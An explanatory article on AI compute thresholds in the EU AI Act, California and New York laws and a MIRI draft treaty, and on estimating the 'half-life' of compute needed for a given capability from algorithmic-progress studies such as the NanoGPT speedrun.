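# The half-life of compute thresholds: estimating how fast the compute needed for a given AI capability halves, and what such estimates cannot show

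## Compute thresholds and why they weaken

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or treaty, above which training an AI model is banned or creates duties for its developer. The first to take effect came in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts, but by then the European Union had adopted its own threshold, and California and New York have since done the same. The threshold stays fixed while the number of operations needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, so the rule covers less and less of what its drafters intended.

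### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP counts the total operations performed, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week. It would take longer in practice, because real clusters run well below their top speed.

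A language model consists of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, and training nudges them until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction, at a cost of roughly two operations per parameter. It then works backward to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. Hence the usual approximation for training compute:

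C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P has to be the number of active parameters.

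The same guidelines also allow compute to be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Post-training is everything after that, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute. They found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, even though post-training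 can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their argument is weaker now because it predates the large reinforcement-learning runs behind today's reasoning models. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count post-training compute too.

Inference compute is what a finished model uses each time it answers. It covers only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. A dense model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a thousand-token answer, while training it on ten trillion tokens would have taken 6 × 10^24, thirty billion times as much. With hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can exceed training compute. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. Developers can also get better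 results by letting a model compute for longer on each question, and a training threshold does not count that extra compute.

### Why regulators chose training compute

Compute thresholds are useful mostly because they can be applied before a model is trained. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants superintelligence research halted, and would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do. But nobody can say with confidence what a new model will be able to do before it exists. Its compute is easier to know in advance, since developers reserve chips long before they start. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate a model's compute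 before the main pretraining run, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

Training compute is also loosely related to capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Another advantage of a high compute threshold is that it exempts universities and small firms, which cannot afford that much compute.

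Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to dodge, since a developer who cuts compute gives up capability, but this holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm. Thresholds weaken as algorithms improve, because developers can then reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as tolerable because they would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and would leave decisions about safeguards to other tests. MIRI's draft puts far more weight on the number, treating crossing the threshold as the offence itself.

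### What an inspector would check

Training compute can serve as a verification anchor, a measurable quantity to which the parties tie an obligation so that others can check compliance. Outsiders can observe a data centre's chips, running hours and electricity use and convert them into FLOP with the hardware formula, but they cannot detect a dangerous capability by inspecting the site.

In the EU, the check begins with the provider's own report, which gives its compute to two significant figures, describes how it was estimated and documents the assumptions. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

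MIRI's draft treaty assumes that states do not trust each other. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a state hands over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China confirm on site that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they must sign before training may begin. The treaty's technical body can later ask for saved copies of the model.

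None of this would catch an undeclared training run, so the draft also relies on counting chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility and appear in a register that each state updates every 90 days. Sixteen H100s perform at most 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. Hiding below the chip limit is therefore impractically slow as long as a dangerous model needs about 10^24 FLOP. If better methods reduced the requirement to 10^22, the hidden cluster could train one in about a week. Scher and colleagues accept that if the requirement fell threefold a year, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors must watch would have to fall at the same rate.

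### The thresholds and what they count

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets the EU's compute threshold and requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. A 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. MIRI's treaty is still a proposal, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls it an example of such an agreement.

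| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk": the provider notifies the Commission, evaluates the model, mitigates risks, reports serious incidents and secures the model |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protections, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours; above $500 million in yearly revenue, also a published safety framework and registration |
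| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban on training |
| | 10^23 | Ban on post-training, aimed at models that predate the treaty |
| | 10^22 | Advance approval and monitoring |

All four rules count post-training, though by different methods. The EU adds together the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that is not public. If a different company modifies the model, it takes on a provider's duties only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. New York also uses a sum, which in the text published by the New York State Senate includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. California covers the same models because New York's final version conforms to the Californian definition, according to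 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate cap on post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were free to download. A treaty could not recall the downloaded models, but it could forbid anyone to modify them extensively. The articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up several post-training runs on the same model, which looks like a gap.

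Compute thresholds mostly miss distillation, the training of a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train the teacher. They do count the compute used to generate the student's training text, unless that text is public. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens with it uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, including those from the teacher, uses another 3 × 10^24. The provider's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, although the student gets much of its ability from a teacher trained with ten times the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but only case by case.

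New York came close to closing this gap. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), the version of the act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The final definition of a frontier model has no such clause. Neither do MIRI's articles on definitions and training, although above 10^22 FLOP its inspectors could refuse distillation by keeping it off the list of approved techniques.

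### How a fixed line loses its coverage

A compute threshold weakens when models trained with less compute than the threshold can do what only models above it could do before. This can happen even as more models cross the threshold every year. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, by Heim and Koessler's figure, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months.

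How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. The EU's presumption targets models that match the most advanced ones at the time, and the Commission states that this standard is not a fixed level of capability, so an ability that has become common may fall outside the category without defeating the rule's purpose. New York's law targets a fixed level of harm: more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. MIRI's treaty is meant to stop anyone from developing a particular kind of system. Rules like these become less effective when a dangerous ability can be achieved with less compute than the threshold.

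Suppose that only models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP can find and exploit flaws in well-defended computer networks without human help, and that a legislature sets its threshold there for that reason. Later, better algorithms and data let a developer train a model with the same ability using 10^25 FLOP. The law does not apply to this model, even though the developer reports its compute honestly and inspectors confirm the figure. How soon this happens depends on the rate of progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The tenfold drop takes about 25 months at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest.

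## Defining the half-life

Fix a capability level, such as a certain score on a test, and let C(t) be the least training compute with which anyone can reach it at time t. If that amount shrinks by the same proportion every month, it follows the curve

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

Here C0 is the compute needed at the start and h is the half-life, the time it takes for that requirement to halve. A developer needs half of C0 after one half-life, a quarter after two, and about a thousandth after ten.

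Most studies report an annual reduction factor r instead, meaning how many times less compute the same capability takes one year later. With h in months, a year holds 12/h halvings, so r = 2^(12/h). Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for h gives

h = 12 ln 2 / ln r

The last column of the table applies the formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Annual reduction factor (r) | Half-life (months) | FLOP needed after two years |
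|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Because of the logarithm, the half-life shortens slowly as r grows, and halving it requires squaring r. Raising r from 16 to 60 shortens the half-life by just one month, yet after two years the two forecasts differ by a factor of 14.

The term "half-life" comes from the physics of radioactive decay. Papers on AI usually use "halving time" or express the same rate as a doubling of efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, uses "efficiency doubling time". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses the same conversion as the table to turn a fourfold annual gain into a halving time of six months. Barnett writes of the "erosion" of training thresholds, which refers to the effect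 on the rule rather than the rate.

### What to hold fixed

The same history of models can yield very different half-lives, depending on what the researcher holds constant, and the choice of capability level alone can change the estimate tenfold. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph. Their estimated halving times were 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, and 0.67 months (about 20 days) for 88%. Older methods could reach an easy level with somewhat more compute, so newer methods save only a moderate amount. At a hard level, older methods might need almost unlimited compute, so any method that reaches it appears to save an enormous amount.

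For language models, the capability level should also specify how long the model may work on each answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models use much more compute at inference. A regulator who applies a half-life measured on an image test or a benchmark to a dangerous skill is assuming that the compute needed for that skill falls at the same rate.

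The definition uses the least compute, not the typical amount, because one dangerous model trained with little compute is enough to defeat a rule. Nobody observes that minimum directly. A released model shows only that the compute used to train it was sufficient, and the first model to reach a level may have used more than it needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million, in a year, so most of the gap must have existed before GPT-5 appeared.

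A model's final training run is also only part of the compute behind it. Earlier experiments, synthetic training data and distillation from a stronger "teacher" model all contribute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis to measure what the final run achieves, but they acknowledge that outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have been trained partly with help from the larger GPT-4.5. When estimating the half-life of a legal threshold, it makes sense to count whatever compute the law counts. The EU leaves out the teacher's own training, so a distilled model that took little compute to train lowers C(t). But distillation requires a teacher that someone has already trained, and MIRI's draft treaty would allow no new ones above 10^24 FLOP. A half-life measured today, without such a cap, could therefore overstate how fast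 the treaty's threshold would weaken, although existing models could still serve as teachers.

The unit matters too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two conversions. Hardware turns an investment i, in dollars, into a compute budget b = f_h(i), and algorithms turn that budget into performance p = f_a(b). Performance as a function of money is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), which improves when either chips or algorithms do. If both improve exponentially, their halving rates add up:

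1/h(money) = 1/h(FLOP) + 1/h(chips)

In their figures for ImageNet, the compute needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months. AI chips doubled the computation they deliver per dollar about every two years. Together, these rates imply that the cost of reaching that accuracy should halve every 6.5 months. It actually fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a half-life of a little over six months. The figures do not cover exactly the same periods, so the close fit is partly luck, but they still show how much faster a requirement can fall in dollars than in FLOP. Cheaper chips let more people train up to a FLOP threshold without lowering the compute that a dangerous model needs.

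Chip-hours are a separate measure, and the one that matters for the treaty's limit on undeclared clusters. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some advances save time and energy without changing the number of operations. One is Flash Attention, a faster way to carry out a central step in today's language models. Such advances let a hidden cluster finish a run sooner even if C(t), measured in FLOP, does not change.

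C(t) is also defined by what the best developer in the world could do, and the best methods are increasingly secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, as Pilz and colleagues note. Rivals now learn of advances through leaks, through staff who change jobs, or by rediscovering them. A developer whose methods are L months out of date needs 2^(L/h) times the minimum compute, where h is the half-life in months. With a half-life of six months and a lag of one year, that is four times as much. If the lag stays constant, this developer's half-life equals the leader's, but if growing secrecy lengthens the lag, its half-life is longer. A legislature has to plan around the leader, which is among the companies it regulates. An inspector looking for a hidden project may care more about what a small, isolated team could do.

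### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in C(t) for a capability that some model has already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) highlights one example, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute. Frontier progress is what better algorithms add to the most capable models at a given compute budget. On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, catch-up progress shifts the curve left and frontier progress shifts it up.

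In the simplest model the two are interchangeable. Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. When b rises by Δb, a developer who keeps compute constant gains Δb in capability, while one who is content with the old capability needs exp(Δb/k) times less compute. Either figure can then be worked out from the other. In practice they come apart. A developer who is catching up can distill the leader's model, and knows from the leader's success that the goal is reachable. The leader has neither advantage. This is why MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up by itself.

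The rate a regulator needs depends on the aim of the rule. New York's law and MIRI's treaty target a fixed level of danger, so the relevant rate is catch-up. If models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP today, the threshold must fall by a factor of r every year to keep covering equally dangerous models, however far the leading models have advanced. Barnett likewise concludes that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it.

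The EU's presumption is aimed at models that match the most advanced ones, so its threshold also depends on the growth of frontier compute, g, which has recently been about fourfold a year. Suppose the Commission wanted to cover every model as good as the best one of a year ago, and suppose the best model is always the one with the largest training run. Last year's best model took 1/g of the compute of today's best, and a developer can now match it with 1/r of that compute. The threshold should therefore be 1/(g × r) of the largest current run, which is a twelfth if g = 4 and r = 3, and a fortieth if r = 10. As long as both rates hold, it should also rise fourfold a year. A threshold tied to a fixed danger would have to fall threefold or tenfold a year, so two laws that start from the same number of FLOP may need amendments in opposite directions.

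### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues explain how old capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead. Their *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more people can reach it. Their *performance effect* is that a given investment yields more performance over time, which helps everyone, including those who spend the most.

They illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a "Capability X" that none of them can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual, by which time the large investor has moved well beyond X. The half-life determines how long the others wait. Someone with a hundredth of the leader's compute is log2(100), or about 6.6, half-lives behind, which is 50 months at r = 3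 and less than 14 months at r = 60.

Pilz and colleagues see that delay as time for society to prepare. The leader can test for the dangerous capability, warn the government and build defences, such as tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works in every field. In biology, for example, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

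Their simple model leaves out a good deal, as they acknowledge. For example, leaders do not keep their budgets constant. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. This spending widens the lead, but it does not stop others from catching up with any particular capability. The lead can also shrink on tasks that have a performance ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Once the leader can improve no further, better efficiency helps only those behind.

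Two of the exceptions matter more for thresholds. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief takes them, others get the capability without any training, and a half-life doesn't measure that. Also, some dangerous tools may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took and too little for any threshold in force to cover. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

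### Why a constant half-life is an assumption

A single value of h implies that C(t) falls at a steady rate, and at the same rate for every capability. Researchers often assume this because they have too little data to estimate anything else. Erdil and Besiroglu say they had too few models per year to estimate each year's rate separately, so they built a constant rate into their equations. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant.

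There is good evidence that progress comes in steps. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that it cut the compute needed for a given prediction error about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues find progress even more concentrated. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and extrapolated the difference to 2023 training budgets. They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they could trace, measured on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated a long way, since their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters.

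When the compute requirement falls in steps, an average half-life is a poor guide to any particular year. If the requirement falls sixteenfold, or four halvings, in one jump every two years, the average half-life is six months. But a threshold set just after a jump would stay accurate for almost two years and then suddenly be sixteen times too high. Barnett considers a larger jump possible, though more speculative, in which a new and far more efficient kind of AI could make training thresholds obsolete.

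The rate may also depend on the capability. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at less than a hundredfold, or a half-life of at least 20 months. At the scale of 2023's models, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain, or a half-life of about 11 months. Ho and colleagues grouped more recent models into narrow bands of capability and found annual reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold. They consider that method unreliable because each band contains few models, so much of the spread may be noise. They also lack the data to test whether requirements fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, although they think it is possible.

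If gains depend on scale, a researcher can measure a finite half-life even when the compute needed for a given capability is not falling. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same transformer design every year, each time with more compute. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale, so a researcher who compares each new model with an LSTM finds that efficiency improves by 63% a year, which is equivalent to a half-life of 17 months. But nobody has invented anything since the first model, so C(t), the compute needed for a given capability, is flat and its half-life is infinite.

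A limit on compute could change the half-life. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by researchers at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If so, a cap on training would slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress so far has favoured large runs, but suggests that under a lasting limit researchers might find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. In that case the half-life could lengthen for capabilities that now take very large runs and shorten for those that take runs just above the permitted size. This is one reason to restrict research as well as training. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict both to hold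 AI back for more than a few months.

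## Estimating the half-life from training runs with equal results

The cleanest way to estimate a half-life is to train older and newer models until they perform equally well, then compare the compute each needed. Researchers run the training themselves, so they don't have to guess at compute figures that companies keep secret. But the training is expensive, so nearly all these experiments use models far smaller than the ones lawmakers worry about.

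### Matching results and counting compute

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a task, a dataset and a result. The result can be an accuracy or a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so that lower is better.
2. Train the oldest method that reaches the result and count the FLOP it used.
3. Train each later method on the same data and stop counting when it first matches the result.
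4. For each date, keep only the method with the lowest count so far. Together these methods form the efficiency frontier.
5. Divide the first count by the last. If the requirement fell by a factor F over m months, the half-life is m × ln 2 / ln F.

The ratio F, called the *compute-equivalent gain* of the new method over the old one, is how many times more compute the old method needs to get the same result.

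In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the boom in neural networks, as their baseline. On ImageNet, the correct label was among AlexNet's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They retrained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match that score. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0 made 22 times fewer passes over the images and used half as many operations per pass.

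Even a controlled comparison like this depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the half-life about 17 months. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how strongly each training step changes a model. This often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs two- to fourfold but hardly affected their final accuracy. The half-life depends even more on the task. In translation, a transformer from 2017 matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, which is a half-life of six months.

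### Fitting a trend to published language models

Retraining a decade of language models would cost too much, so a team led by Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu at the research group Epoch used published results. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they found 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a known date, size, amount of training text and loss on one of three standard text collections. The main fit uses at most three models from any one paper, which excludes about 50.

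They began with a standard scaling law, in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters (P) and more training tokens (D), and added terms for time:

loss = (A / P^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A, B, α and β describe how loss depends on size and data, and a and b describe how fast methods improve. After t years, a model with P parameters performs like an older one with P × e^(at/α) parameters. The number of parameters needed for a given loss therefore halves every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and the number of tokens every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to P × D, so the two rates add:

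1/h = 1/h(parameters) + 1/h(tokens)

The estimated half-life was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

From 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain close to that size. Better methods and bigger training runs also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Excluding transformer models barely changed the central estimate, which was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative half-life would mean that the compute requirement was rising.

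Whitfill (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The equation treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If the developers with the best methods also run the largest training runs, the fit attributes some of the gains from their methods to their extra compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If developers with little compute have the best methods, because they have to economise, the estimate is too high. Anson Ho, returning to the subject for Epoch AI in 2026, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but it made little difference. With updated data, Ho's central estimate is still about threefold a year, but the interval now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold,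 which corresponds to a half-life of between 2 and 20 months.

The fit also cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model designs from GPT-2 to the recent OLMo-2, and datasets from the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText to today's much larger and more carefully filtered collections. Patel and Han write that a naive reading of their result is that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. The distinction matters less for a compute threshold than for explaining past progress, since better text also reduces the compute a developer needs. But an experiment that trains every model on the same text misses the part of the fall in compute that comes from better text.

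### A worked example: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that fixes both the result and the hardware. Under the rules, which Keller Jordan (2024) published in *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text, as fast as possible, on eight H100 chips. They may change almost anything except the text, and must submit enough runs to show that their result was not luck. The target comes from a 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes. In a July note, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, counted 82 records from May 2024 to April 2026, with a combined speed-up of 33 times. Training time therefore halved about five times in just under two years, or once every four and a half months.

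The dated records show how much this average hides.

| Period | Training time (minutes) | Speed-up | Half-life (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.93 | 15.3 | 2.0 |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 to 1.43 | 2.1 | 12 to 13 |
| May 2024 to April 2026 | 45 to about 1.36 | 33 | 4.5 |

The second row starts slightly higher because the organisers changed how they timed the runs. Within the first period, the record fell from 24.9 minutes to 5.03 in the 46 days to 19 November 2024, a half-life of 20 days. Progress then slowed so much that some followers thought the contest was finished. But the record later fell by a fifth within a few months, as *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts.

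The early pace was mostly contestants catching up with existing research. In April, METR (2026) analyzed the first 77 records and found that the first 20 mainly imported or adapted techniques from elsewhere. Only one of those 20, a training method called Muon, originated in the contest, compared with a third of the later records. Of the 31-fold speed-up at that point, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and new ones 1.6. The 45-minute starting point was therefore much less efficient than existing techniques allowed, and the two-month half-life measures how quickly skilled volunteers can catch up. The later half-life of about a year is closer to the time it takes for the minimum compute needed to halve.

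Another way to correct for the slow start is to date the baseline by the age of its technology. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post from the team behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treats the baseline as GPT-2 technology from 2019 and spreads the roughly 30-fold gain over seven years. This gives an annual reduction factor of 1.61 and a half-life of about 17 months. Better training text, which the contest does not allow, might raise the total gain to 300-fold and shorten the half-life to ten or eleven months, but that estimate relies on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

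The contest measures training time, whereas thresholds count operations, but the difference seems small here. The same post estimates, with AI help, the FLOP used for each record. It finds that improvements other than reducing FLOP, such as using the chips more fully, sped up training by only about 1.1 times over the whole contest.

A bigger problem is that the contest's training runs are so small. By early 2025 the winning run processed 0.73 billion tokens, which by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The EU's threshold is roughly twenty million times higher. Jordan concedes that some of the contest's tricks probably work only on small models. When he scaled up the October 2024 method to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a reasoning test for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving, whereas on the small model that week's methods were about 3.5 times faster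 than the baseline. Other ideas do carry over, and the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted Muon. But a contest at one scale cannot show which ideas will work at larger scales, or whether their benefits will shrink or grow.

### Gains that grow with scale

To measure how gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where an old method using compute C matches a new one using C / f(C). If f is constant, the innovation is *scale-invariant*, and a small experiment is enough to measure the gain. If f varies with C, the innovation is *scale-dependent*, and a small experiment can be badly misleading about the gain at larger scales.

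The first experiments were ablations, which replaced one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters with an older version and measured the extra compute needed to reach the same loss. Most components mattered little. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44 and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. The largest single gain, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising signals before each processing step instead of after it.

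The gains also do not multiply. If they did, the modern transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, its predecessor, but the measured figure was 7.9. Components work best with others of their own generation, so replacing a new part with an old one in a modern model overstates the new part's value. Even with generous estimates from other research added for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total gain stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

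To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = k × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, which suggests those improvements are scale-invariant.

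The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. With a hundred times more compute, developers following the Kaplan rule of 2020 would make the model 29 times bigger and use 3.5 times more text, while those following the Chinchilla rule of 2022 would increase each tenfold. The rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but different results in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules using published scaling laws, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

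Extrapolated to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the change of rule by a factor of 3.7, and the other changes together by a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is almost seven times larger. Better data and innovations the team did not test could account for the difference.

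The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Ho points out that the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the estimates for the largest models extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their result is to the gap between the two exponents. If the gap were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with the curves pinned to the experimental results at 10^16 FLOP. The corresponding half-lives are about 15 and 9 months. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Still, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variant Gundlach and colleagues tried.

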